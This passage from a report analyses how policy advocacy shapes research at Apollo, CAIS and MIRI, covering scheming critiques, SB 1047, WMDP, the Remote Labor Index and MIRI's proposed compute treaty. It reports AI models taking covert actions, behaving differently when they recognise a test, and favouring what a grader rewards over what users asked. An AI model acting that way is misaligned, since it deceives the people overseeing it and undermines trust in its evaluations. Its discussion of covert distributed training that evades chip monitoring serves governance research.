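Apollo's advice is only as good as the evidence that scheming is a real danger. In 2025 Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, which Apollo briefs, questioned that evidence in the paper *Lessons from a Chimp*. They compared research on scheming with scientists' attempts in the 1970s to teach apes human language. Some of those scientists believed that chimpanzees were forming sentences in sign language, but one team reviewed its recordings of a chimpanzee called Nim and concluded that he had mostly been imitating his teachers.

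Summerfield and colleagues thought that researchers studying scheming risked making similar mistakes. They objected that some claims about scheming rest on anecdotes, as summarised in the Center for AI Safety's *ML Safety Newsletter 15*. A striking transcript shows that something happened once, but not how often it happens or under what conditions. They also objected to missing controls. If a model lies after researchers give it a goal and a reason to hide it, the researchers need to repeat the test without the goal or the reason before they can say what caused the lie. Finally, they criticised *mentalistic language*, words such as "intends" or "wants" that attribute human states of mind to a model when a simpler explanation might do.

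The critique alone cannot show that policy work distorted the research. Policy goals could produce all of these faults, since a frightening transcript is more likely to persuade a minister than a table of error rates. But the ape researchers made the same mistakes when they weren't promoting any law, so enthusiasm for a new subject may be enough to explain them.

One reply is that Apollo's 2024 study made a narrower claim than its critics sometimes suppose. It found that models *can* scheme when researchers push them hard, and a few clear cases are enough to show that. They cannot show that models would scheme unprompted, which is what matters most for a law. Motives are also worth investigating despite the difficulty. In *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models*, a report on joint work with Apollo, OpenAI points out that training might remove a model's tendency to scheme or merely teach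 it to hide the tendency better. The two outcomes look the same from outside, so counting bad actions is not enough.

Later studies dealt with some of the criticism. That joint work compared models before and after training against scheming, which gave measured rates rather than an anecdote. Covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13% to 0.4% of test cases. But other joint research found that models behave differently when they recognise a test, so part of such an improvement may come from that recognition. Another study found that as reinforcement learning progresses, models can increasingly favour what they expect a grader to reward over what the user asked for. This suggests a more ordinary motive than a secret plan, and it fits METR's finding that agents at OpenAI seemed mainly to be pursuing a better score.

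The evidence that models deceive people is therefore much stronger than it was in 2024, and it no longer comes only from staged tests. The evidence that they hide long-term aims of their own remains weaker. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* warns policymakers that findings from staged experiments are "easy to misread" and do not show that today's AI systems are plotting against people.

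Apollo has changed its research in the direction the critics wanted. In January 2026, Apollo's *We Need a Science of Scheming* called for work on what causes scheming and which causes grow stronger as training expands. By May, evaluations had become Apollo's second priority. In October, Apollo's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* acknowledged that people had used "scheming" to mean different things, and narrowed its question to whether models try to subvert the mechanisms that align and control them.

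Apollo has also published a result that was awkward for its policy work. The governance team had proposed that companies and governments watch for early warnings in the form of "precursory capabilities", the smaller skills that make up a dangerous ability. Apollo's researchers then reported that their tests for the precursors of scheming had "limited predictive power" for their fuller tests of scheming. The result concerned only one kind of danger, but an organisation that let policy goals decide what it published might have withheld it. However, the governance team's overview of its work presents the early-warning proposals without discussing this result.

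The Senate testimony is a better place to look for the influence of policy on reporting. In his account of it, Hobbhahn describes scheming models as ones that "knowingly deceive humans to pursue their own goals". Summerfield and colleagues had warned about this kind of language, and it suggests more about a model's state of mind than the narrower question Apollo's evaluators published the next day. He may simply have wanted to be clear to non-specialists. But senators deciding on a law needed to know how much of the evidence concerned models trying to get a better score and how much concerned hidden aims, because the two may call for different remedies.

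## Center for AI Safety: research with a separate lobbying arm

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) is more openly political than METR or Apollo. Its sister organisation, the CAIS Action Fund, hires lobbyists and co-sponsored a contested bill, while CAIS itself does research and organises public statements about AI. The two are legally separate but have the same leader, the same address and similar names, so their history is a good test of how well a separate lobbying arm protects a research body.

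### The charity and the Action Fund

Dan Hendrycks, who runs CAIS, was already well known in machine learning for creating MMLU, for years a standard test of language models. CAIS does its own research and supports other people's. According to Impala's *Center for AI Safety Inc*, which summarises the charity's tax filing, CAIS spent $2.8 million in 2023 on a cluster of 256 specialised chips that outside researchers could use for free. More than 200 used it, and 70% of those who answered a survey said their projects would have been impossible at the same scale without it. CAIS spent another $1.2 million on courses, fellowships and events to bring people into the field.

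The Action Fund dates from 2023. Its senior policy counsel told the technology news site Pirate Wires (2024) that CAIS set it up "partially" because Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, had made contact and CAIS wanted a body that could do more direct policy work.

| | CAIS | Action Fund |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | 501(c)(3) charity, which may lobby only a little | 501(c)(4), which may lobby without limit |
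| Hendrycks's role | Executive and research director | Unpaid president, five hours a week |
| Other leadership | | Varun Krovi, executive director and former congressional chief of staff |
| Address | 555 Montgomery Street, San Francisco | The same suite |
| Known donors | Mostly Good Ventures | Names withheld from the public filing |

The Action Fund spent $139,139 in 2023 and $2.39 million in 2024, according to its tax filing, which Siviq republishes. In 2024 it had four employees and paid outside lobbyists $501,237. Under the 501(h) spending test, a charity would need a total budget of about $7 million a year before it could spend that much on lobbying.

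The filing also shows how little legal separation requires. The Action Fund's board had two voting members, only one of them independent. The Action Fund reported that it was not related to any other organisation. That may well be correct, because the IRS is asking about control, and sharing a president does not by itself give one organisation control of the other. Still, few outsiders would call the two organisations unrelated, because the same man leads both from the same office.

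The Action Fund does not have to name the donors who gave it $3.5 million in 2024, so outsiders cannot check whether the same people fund the research and the lobbying. CAIS's funders are easier to trace because foundations report their grants. Grantable's *Center for AI Safety Inc* lists $13.0 million in grants to CAIS for 2023 and 2024, about 70% of it from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. OpenAI's nonprofit gave CAIS $333,333 in 2024, the year OpenAI opposed the Action Fund's bill.

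Having two organisations does let the lobbyists choose how they present their work. CAIS describes its mission as reducing "societal-scale risks" from AI. On its website, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund puts American leadership in AI and threats to national security first, which is probably a better way to start a conversation in Congress. Leicht thought advocates lose this freedom when they work for a research organisation.

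### California's SB 1047

Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The Action Fund co-sponsored it with the youth group Encode Justice and the progressive campaign group Economic Security California Action. In California, an outside sponsor backs a bill and often helps write it.

The final version, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ calculations. Before training one, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, make sure it could be shut down completely, and publish a safety plan with only limited redactions. The plan had to explain how the developer would test for "critical harms", which included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks or autonomous crimes. From 2026 the developer would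 have had to hire an outside auditor every year. The bill also protected whistleblowers and let the state's attorney general sue.

It is hard to say how much of this came from CAIS. Pirate Wires reported that the Action Fund helped draft the bill. The blogger behind Astral Codex Ten supported the bill and spoke to other supporters, but could only "imagine" that CAIS had provided technical expertise. The blog credited Economic Security with one part, a public computing cluster for researchers.

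CAIS's scientific standing is easier to see in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis committee staff wrote for legislators that April. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, had argued that the bill dealt with nightmare scenarios that had "no basis in reality". The staff answered with a one-sentence statement about extinction that CAIS had organised in 2023 and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed. They also quoted the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio in support of the bill. CAIS's own letter cited METR's warning that it was no longer obvious that new models couldn't copy themselves or cause a catastrophe.

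This was good evidence that serious people believed in the danger, but it had much less bearing on whether a computing threshold was the right way to identify dangerous models, or whether developers could comply. Sam Altman, for example, had signed the 2023 statement, but OpenAI opposed the bill.

Few people distinguished the charity from its lobbying arm. The committee's staff named the Action Fund as a co-sponsor on the first page of their analysis, then called CAIS "a co-sponsor" when they quoted its letter. Astral Codex Ten also named CAIS as the sponsor, as did From the New World, a hostile newsletter that called it "the Doomer-backed Center for AI Safety". If legislative staff conflated the two in a formal analysis, a busier official probably would too. Zhang found in an experiment on *Nature* that a political act by one institution can lower trust in others, and here people treated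 the two institutions as one.

Opponents attacked the sponsors' science as well as the bill. In Context Fund's *Alternative to SB 1047*, an investor told Wiener that the sponsors had cherry-picked views from people they funded and published key writings on blogs without peer review. The cherry-picking charge has some merit because many researchers in the field used CAIS's free chips, but Hinton and Bengio did not depend on CAIS for their careers. The charge about peer review was a poor description of CAIS's technical work, some of which appeared that summer at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference.

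Both sides pointed legislators to eminent scientists and questioned each other's motives. Among the opponents, Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor, wrote that the bill would badly harm open-source AI, and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, cited Li when she came out against it. Astral Codex Ten quoted a complaint that these statements never mentioned Li's start-up, which had money from Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm that was campaigning against the bill.

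Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Anthropic had first asked for changes, and Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* attributes many of the final amendments to the company. In July, critics told Fortune (2024) that the bill was vague and that developers feared liability for what customers did with their models. Fortune (2024) reported that by late August eight members of Congress had asked the governor to veto the bill, and Pelosi had called it "well-intentioned but ill informed". It still passed the Assembly by 49 votes to 15 and the Senate by 29 to 9.

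### The stake in Gray Swan

Hendrycks had also co-founded Gray Swan, a company that sells AI security tools and launched publicly on 16 July 2024. Three days later, Pirate Wires pointed out that Gray Swan's products seemed well suited to supplying the data that the bill's auditors would need. The bill might therefore have brought customers to a company part-owned by the head of the organisation that helped write the bill.

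Gray Swan (2024) replied on 25 July. It took no position on SB 1047, said it would never be an auditing company and promised not to design its products to meet the bill's audit requirements. Hendrycks gave up his entire stake "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict" and stayed on as an unpaid adviser.

This answered the financial objection quickly and almost completely, whereas Apollo still sells the monitoring that its chief executive recommends to Congress. But Hendrycks acted only after a critic raised the matter, and the Action Fund had been sponsoring the bill since at least April. If he had sold or declared the stake when the sponsorship began, opponents would have had nothing to discover.

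Astral Codex Ten first wrote that Hendrycks had given away about $20 million of shares, and cited this as proof that he was incorruptible. It later explained that his Gray Swan stake was worth far less, and that the $20 million figure referred to equity he said he had turned down at xAI, Musk's AI company, which Hendrycks advised.

### The veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that it regulated models by their size and cost and ignored whether anyone used them in high-risk settings. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science".

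The governor's criticism was awkward for a research organisation because it concerned its own bill. In 2024 nobody had strong evidence about which models would be dangerous. Wiener defended the threshold by arguing that performance rises fairly predictably with computing power, and that nobody could rule out hazardous abilities in models larger than any yet trained. This is a reasonable argument for testing the largest models, but it does not show that smaller ones are safe.

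Supporters of the bill doubted Newsom's stated reason for the veto. Astral Codex Ten suspected that he was repaying wealthy donors and wrote that nobody actually wanted the bill rejected for sparing small models. But a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce had made Newsom's argument in April, when it told the Senate committee that smaller models could pose much greater risks than large ones. The coalition may not have wanted small models regulated either, but Newsom did not invent the argument. His motives remain unclear, but the veto shows that CAIS could persuade most of the legislature that the danger was real and still lose on the design of the rule.

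A weaker law, SB 53, followed in 2025. It makes the largest developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits before passing it, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The Action Fund did not sponsor the law, though its former partner Encode did.

### WMDP: a test of hazardous knowledge

CAIS was studying some of the dangers that the Action Fund was lobbying about. In March 2024, Li, Pan and colleagues published *The WMDP Benchmark*. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. The benchmark has 3,668 multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biology, 408 on chemistry and 1,987 on cybersecurity. CAIS built it with Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, and with academics and specialists from groups such as SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit.

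The team could not publish questions that taught people to make weapons, so it asked about knowledge that precedes or is closely related to the dangerous kind, and removed anything too sensitive. A high score shows that a model can answer many questions about the relevant science, but it does not show whether the model could help a novice in a laboratory.

The team also used the benchmark to test *unlearning*, the removal of knowledge from a model after training. Their method scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes hazardous text and holds that activity steady when it processes ordinary text. In one small open model, the method lowered the biology score from about 64% to 31%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, and lowered the score on a general knowledge test by only about one point.

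Policy plainly influenced the research question. The paper begins with President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and its concern about biological, chemical and cyber weapons, and SB 1047 named the same dangers. Grantable also lists a 2024 grant to CAIS of $190,000 for "Removing Hazardous Knowledge from AIs", so funding favoured the same topic. It is reasonable to study what a government is worried about, and the need to publish safely seems to have shaped the design more than any political aim did. The name is harder to defend, because more than half of the questions concern cybersecurity, which few people would class with weapons of mass destruction.

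Other researchers have widely used WMDP and also criticised it. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) found that training a model on as few as ten unrelated examples could recover most of the supposedly deleted knowledge, so the unlearning method had mostly hidden it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that models could get nearly a third of the biology questions right from the answer choices alone. Both groups still used WMDP in their own experiments, so they evidently thought it useful, but a legislator who took a low score as proof of safety would have been misled.

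xAI wrote WMDP into its framework for managing risk. That is less impressive as an independent endorsement than it looks, given that Hendrycks was xAI's safety adviser. By 2025 CAIS was working with SecureBio on a harder test, the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about practical problems in the laboratory and so comes closer to what policymakers wanted to know in the first place.

### The Remote Labor Index

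Political debate about AI had meanwhile spread to jobs, and CAIS's research followed. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), another collaboration with Scale AI, tested whether AI agents could do freelance work that someone had paid for. The team bought finished projects from experienced freelancers, together with the original instructions and files, and kept 240 of them. These projects included architectural drawings, animations, product designs, games and data analysis. The average project had taken a person about 29 hours and cost about $630.

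An agent receives the same instructions and files as the freelancer. Human judges then decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The *automation rate* is the share of projects that pass. In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5%, or six of 240 projects.

Scores have risen quickly since then. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. With 240 projects, the sampling error on the top score is roughly six percentage points either way, so Fable's lead is too large to be explained by sampling error.

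The index complements METR's time horizon because it covers messier work and uses people to judge quality. But it leaves out jobs that require talking to the client or working in a team, and freelance projects have unusually clear instructions. An automation rate of 41% does not mean that AI could take over 41% of remote jobs. The term is easy to misread that way, so anyone who cites the number when briefing a legislator should explain this.

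The first result is good evidence that CAIS did not shape its reporting to suit its politics. A group that wanted only to alarm people about AI would be unlikely to announce that the best agent failed at 97.5% of its assignments. CAIS presented the index as a common factual basis for debate about automation, and the low starting point has made the later rise more believable. An AI company now quotes the index when it launches a model, which suggests that developers take it seriously, although a company has reason to quote a test on which it leads.

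Outsiders have to take more on trust here than with WMDP, because CAIS and Scale keep nearly all of the projects private. They do this so that developers cannot train on the projects, but it also stops other researchers from repeating the whole test. Scale also has a commercial interest, since it sells services to AI developers, and Meta bought almost half of it in 2025.

### Two public statements

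In May 2023 CAIS published a statement urging the world to make preventing human extinction by AI "a global priority", as it should with dangers like nuclear war and pandemics. Hinton, Bengio, Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed it, along with hundreds of other researchers and public figures.

The statement worked partly because it asked for so little. People who disagreed about which laws to pass could all sign it, and it put no company at a disadvantage to another. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, quoted it to the European Parliament that September, and the Californian committee used it seven months later. Critics thought it directed attention to the wrong problem. The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan told the BBC that current AI was nowhere near capable of causing such disasters and that talk of them distracted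 people from harms already happening. The statement also gave no evidence beyond the signatures, so officials could learn from it what eminent people feared, which is worth knowing, but not their reasons.

On 18 November 2026, CAIS organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. CAIS counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

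Some signers were safety researchers and others were *accelerationists*, who want AI to advance faster. The wide range of signers in 2023 was impressive because they all endorsed the same fear. The range in 2026 is more ambiguous, because a safety researcher may have signed because they think Anthropic is moving too fast, and an accelerationist because they find its warnings hypocritical. Both can accept the sentence but would want a government to do opposite things.

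The charge concerns Anthropic's conduct, and much of it is on the public record. "Not safe" is a broader judgment that depends on the standard used. Anthropic had admitted METR's evaluators a month earlier and let them publish their conclusions, and a fair assessment would have to weigh that against the abandoned commitments. An official also cannot tell from a statement about one company whether its rivals are any better. CAIS could address this by publishing its criteria and applying them to every frontier company.

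CAIS has particular reason to do so, because its leader, Hendrycks, has advised xAI and it has taken money from OpenAI's nonprofit, and both companies compete with Anthropic. OpenAI's grant was under 3% of the grants that Grantable lists for those two years, and Hendrycks says he refused shares in xAI, so neither tie is evidence that anyone paid for the statement. But a verdict against a single company helps its competitors, and this one came as Anthropic was preparing to go public. CAIS would struggle to pass METR's reasonable-outsider test for conflicts of interest here.

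The statement could also affect how people see CAIS's measurements. Anthropic published its record score on the Remote Labor Index on 9 November, nine days before CAIS called the company unsafe. Human judges decide those scores, and almost nobody outside can check them. If Anthropic's next model does badly, the company's supporters may blame the judges. CAIS can limit the damage by hiding from the judges which company's agent produced the work, and by letting an outside group regrade a sample.

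CAIS can criticise AI companies more freely than METR can, because it can run its benchmarks on models that anyone can buy and has no special access to lose. Public criticism may also help it with some officials. Those in the White House who thought AI evaluators were too close to the leading companies would find it harder to say that of an organisation that had just gathered 1,000 signatures against Anthropic. None of the experiments on advocacy tested what happens when a research body condemns a company by name, so CAIS is risking its reputation without that evidence.

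## Machine Intelligence Research Institute: from technical research to a political goal

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, spent most of its history on *alignment*, the problem of making an AI system pursue the aims its makers intend. Since 2023 it has prioritised persuading governments to stop the development of the most capable AI worldwide. This goes much further than a bill backed by CAIS's lobbying arm, which would have let companies continue building large models under supervision. MIRI also has a research team that studies how to enforce such a ban.

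### Why MIRI changed course

MIRI had reversed itself before. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, on the assumption that a more intelligent machine would also be more moral. He came to think this assumption was completely wrong, and by about 2003 MIRI had turned to alignment. From 2013 its researchers worked mainly on *agent foundations*, the theory of how an ideal reasoner would form beliefs and make decisions, and in 2017 they moved to a programme that involved much more engineering. Nate Soares, now MIRI's president, wrote in December 2020 that this programme had "largely failed", and MIRI began to cut back its alignment research around then. On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky announced a new strategy of "death with dignity". The announcement was ostensibly an April Fool's joke, as Kraus (2025) recalls in *The Case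 for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, but MIRI's leaders did think the outlook was grim.

MIRI's 2024 strategy update explained why it had turned to politics. MIRI thought alignment research, its own and other people's, was moving too slowly to prevent a disaster. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected, which made it seem that less time was left. The public and policymakers had also listened more than MIRI expected. In March 2023, Yudkowsky had called in TIME magazine for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs. According to MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), the article was the most viewed page on TIME's website for a week and prompted worried questions at a White House press briefing. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had begun to warn about extinction too. MIRI still thought a political solution was very unlikely, but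 more likely to work than any other plan.

The argument depends on comparing two small chances, that alignment research will succeed and that politics will. MIRI had much better evidence about research, which it had tried for well over a decade. Its hopes for politics rested on about a year of press attention, which is weak evidence that the United States and China will sign a treaty. One dissenter argued in a footnote to the update that research was still MIRI's comparative advantage over the longer term. The dissenter thought technical work on matters such as safety standards, aimed at regulators and scientific advisers, would be more useful than philosophical arguments aimed at the public.

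MIRI's communications team had grown from 5 people to 13 by March 2026 (MIRI, 2026). Its budget for that year was about $8 million, including $3.2 million for outreach and $2.3 million for research, a category in which MIRI includes most of its governance work. It now does only a small amount of alignment research. The shift to campaigning also put its income at risk, because MIRI did not know how many of the donors who had funded its mathematical work would fund a campaign. In December 2025 it launched its first fundraiser in six years, with a target of $6 million (MIRI, 2025). People who give to this fundraiser are funding the campaign against superintelligence, so MIRI would probably lose some of them if it changed direction again.

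MIRI is still a 501(c)(3) charity, and it acknowledged in the 2024 update that this limits its policy programmes. It works with other organisations that are freer to campaign. If it has chosen the spending test, a budget of $8 million would let it spend about $550,000 a year on lobbying, including at most $137,500 on appeals to the public. MIRI's June newsletter, *Announcing* (2026), encouraged readers to ask their political representatives to support an international halt. That comes close to grass-roots lobbying, although the newsletter named no bill.

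### The Technical Governance Team

MIRI started its work on technical governance in 2024. The Technical Governance Team needs people who understand AI chips, data centres, computer security and how companies train models, and who also know how past arms-control treaties worked. Its work falls between technical safety research and policy research because the team studies engineering questions, but mostly about hardware and treaties, not about how models behave. Outside fellows and trainees do some of the projects listed on MIRI's governance blog. The team had six papers at a 2026 workshop of ICML, the machine-learning conference.

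The team's 2025 research agenda describes four ways in which governments might respond to advanced AI. MIRI rated each of them for four dangers, the last of which is that a bad regime or set of values becomes permanent:

| Scenario | What happens | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Countries build the means to stop AI development together, and later use them | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
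| US National Project | The US government races to build advanced AI and control it worldwide | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | Companies carry on with little interference | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Countries hold one another back by threatening to sabotage AI projects | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

The *Off Switch* is the technical, legal and institutional machinery that would let the world stop AI development if it decided to. The *Halt* is the decision to use it, and the team thinks a halt might have to last for decades. Someone can want an Off Switch without wanting a Halt. The team thinks the case for an Off Switch "should be uncontroversial", which is a little optimistic, because governments could also abuse the power to stop AI projects anywhere in the world.

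*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) turned the favoured scenario into a draft treaty. *Superintelligence* here means AI substantially smarter than humans at every mental task. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The ban would start at a hundredth of the level at which SB 1047 would have required precautions. It would have prohibited the training of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations. People could keep using existing models.

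The coalition would also restrict research that could lead to superintelligence or make cheating easier, and would put pressure on countries outside it through sanctions and export controls. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the world would lose some benefits of AI, the United States would give up its technological lead, inspections might leak secrets, industry and financial markets would suffer, and the agreement might help authoritarian governments. They also concede that the political will for the agreement does not exist. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) gives a short version for general readers, and a conference on safe and ethical AI included Scher and colleagues' work in its proceedings in July 2026.

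### How to check a limit on computing power

Suppose a country accepts the ceiling of 10²⁴ calculations and its rival wants to know whether it is cheating. The total computation in a training run is

*C* = *n* × *r* × *u* × *t*

where *n* is the number of chips, *r* is the top speed of each, *u* is the fraction of that speed the run achieves and *t* is the time in seconds. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision calculations a second. If a run achieves half of that, 16 chips together do 1.6 × 10¹⁶ a second. They would need about a week to reach 10²² and two years to reach 10²⁴. With 16,000 chips, the forbidden run would take about 17 hours.

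These figures are why the treaty would let nobody keep more than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025), or the equivalent, outside a monitored building. A group of chips small enough to escape monitoring would be too slow to do much harm by itself, so inspectors would have to find the large groups. New chips are fairly easy to track because few companies can make them. To find chips already sold, Scher and colleagues would combine sales records, electricity use, intelligence, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. A *Summary* of an earlier report by the team describes inspectors counting the chips in a data centre, looking for tampering and installing cameras, and compares this to the START treaties on nuclear weapons.

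Inspectors can count the chips in a data centre without knowing what the chips are being used for. The data centre might be running a finished model for customers, which the treaty allows, or training a new one. One method the team has studied is to limit the speed of the connections between small groups of chips. A small group can often run a finished model by itself, so the data centre can still serve its customers. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange updates constantly, so the limit would make a large training run impractically slow. Another method uses a *trusted execution environment*, a sealed-off part of a chip that can prove which program it ran without revealing the data. Operators will also worry that secrets can leak through side channels such as power use, and the team has surveyed ways to add defences to existing buildings.

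Someone determined to cheat could spread the work over many small sites. A hundred sites with 16 chips each would have 1,600 chips, enough to complete the forbidden run in about a week if the internet were as fast as the cables inside a data centre. The internet is much slower, but researchers keep finding ways to train with less communication. In April 2026 the team published a study of whether such covert training could undermine a pause.

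Even a perfect count of chips would become less useful over time. According to the team's blog, the computing needed to match an existing model's abilities may be falling as much as 60-fold a year. At that rate, the abilities of a model that takes 6 × 10²⁵ calculations now could be matched within the treaty's ceiling in a year. The treaty therefore restricts research as well as chips, but the research restrictions are much harder to verify. Inspectors can count processors, but they would depend on interviews and whistleblowers to detect banned research.

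Many people who don't want a halt could use this engineering. Export-control officials need to know where chips have gone. A regulator whose rules set a computing threshold needs a way to tell whether a company has passed it, and a hospital renting computers might want proof that nobody has read its data. Governments that agreed to a six-month slowdown could use the engineering too. "Pacing the Frontier" called for tools of this kind, and few of the employees behind it would sign MIRI's treaty.

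In *Import AI 421*, an issue of his newsletter, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark showed one way to separate MIRI's research from its political aim. He described the MIRI team's paper on what it would take to stop or slow AI, then mentioned the title of the book that MIRI's leaders were about to publish. He added that the title "should tell you where they're coming from as an organization".

### Did the conclusion come first?

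Critics can make a simple case against treating this research as evidence for a halt:

1. MIRI had already decided that governments should halt frontier AI development before the team existed.
2. It set up the team to help bring that about.
3. The team was therefore very likely to recommend a halt, whatever it found.
4. A recommendation that would have come out the same either way is not evidence that it is right.

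MIRI's own documents establish the first premise. Yudkowsky demanded a moratorium in March 2023. In a *Written statement* to a US Senate forum that November, MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon (2023), asked for a registry of advanced chips, research into ways to verify what computers are doing, and a global coalition that would not build smarter-than-human AI until scientists agreed it was safe. These are the main parts of the treaty, which appeared two years later. The 2024 strategy update also recommended building an "off switch", more than a year before the agenda compared it with three alternatives.

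The second premise is also sound. In the update, MIRI said part of its future research would support its policy and communications goals, and the first heading of its communications strategy is "The Objective: Shut it Down". Some of the same people also do both kinds of work. In autumn 2026 Aaron Scher, listed first among the draft treaty's authors, wrote a position piece that MIRI's three leaders endorsed on the institute's behalf.

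The third premise is an inference about what the researchers would have done, but a reasonable one. People who doubt that AI development should stop are unlikely to apply to join the team, and those already there would find it awkward to publish a ranking that put the Halt last.

The fourth premise is right, but it applies to less of the team's work than critics might think. A result supports a claim to the extent that it would have been less likely if the claim were false. If the team had a 99% chance of recommending a halt whether or not a halt was wise, the recommendation is no evidence that a halt is wise. The engineering is different, because a test of connection limits can fail. MIRI also published the finding about 60-fold progress and, in August 2026, a project on models that improve by computing for longer when they answer. Both make it harder to defend controlling AI with a fixed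 limit on computing, so MIRI's decision to publish them is a good reason to trust it on chips.

MIRI can reply that the case for a halt rests on its earlier technical work, and that the governance team's job is to find out how to carry out a halt, not to prove that case. Similarly, an engineer who designs seals for nuclear warheads does not have to show that disarmament is wise. Scher and colleagues say they "will not fully defend" the claim that developers are failing at alignment. They also argue that a 10% chance of extinction would justify the treaty, and that some people may want a halt for other reasons, such as preventing war or mass unemployment.

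This answers the charge of circular reasoning for the engineering, but not for the table of scenarios, which compares a halt with the alternatives as well as explaining how to carry one out. The table's ratings depend on the disputed premise, because someone who thought alignment fairly easy would not rate the US National Project "High" for loss of control, and might then prefer it to a halt. MIRI says the ratings come from its own analysis. It would be useful for outside experts with different views on alignment to fill in the same table.

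The reply also makes the argument depend on the earlier work, which supports the conclusion less firmly than MIRI's confidence suggests. *The Problem*, a short statement of MIRI's case, argues mainly that AI will not stop at human ability and that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethal. The policy also depends on the claim that nobody will learn in time how to give a superintelligence the right goals. MIRI's long failure to solve alignment is some evidence that the problem is hard. But most of MIRI's alignment work was on theory or on systems unlike today's, and one group's failure cannot show that others will fail with different methods.

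Critics also point to Yudkowsky's record. A commenter on MIRI's communications strategy objected that Yudkowsky had expected a small group to write a self-improving program and had dismissed neural networks, which all the leading models now use. His defenders say that the type of system was never important to his argument. This defence protects the argument from his mistakes, but it also means he gets little credit for how AI has developed. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, criticised the lack of evidence in MIRI's book. They run Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say it will destroy the world, so they have a stake in the answer as well. Nobody can safely experiment on a superintelligence, and a structural argument may be all anyone can offer before one exists. But the less people can test an argument, the less certain they should be of its conclusion,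 and MIRI is asking governments to act on near certainty.

### The book and its readers

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025, and they meant the title literally. In *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*, Albergotti (2025) asked Yudkowsky about the risk of sounding alarmist. "Will some people be turned off? Maybe," he replied, but someone had to say what was happening. MIRI presents this bluntness as an advantage. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, Scott Alexander recalls that when he was giving out grants for AI work, he asked MIRI what it had that better-connected groups lacked, and it answered "moral clarity".

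The book became a bestseller, with endorsements from Bengio, the actress Whoopi Goldberg, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon and the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke. Reviewers disagreed sharply. Stephen Marche compared it to a Scientology manual in The New York Times, according to the Wikipedia article *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, pointed out that Yudkowsky had once predicted that nanotechnology would destroy humanity by 2010, but added that a "serial doom-monger" can still be right. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, wrote that the book's authors had seen further ahead than he had, and that he was changing his views as a result.

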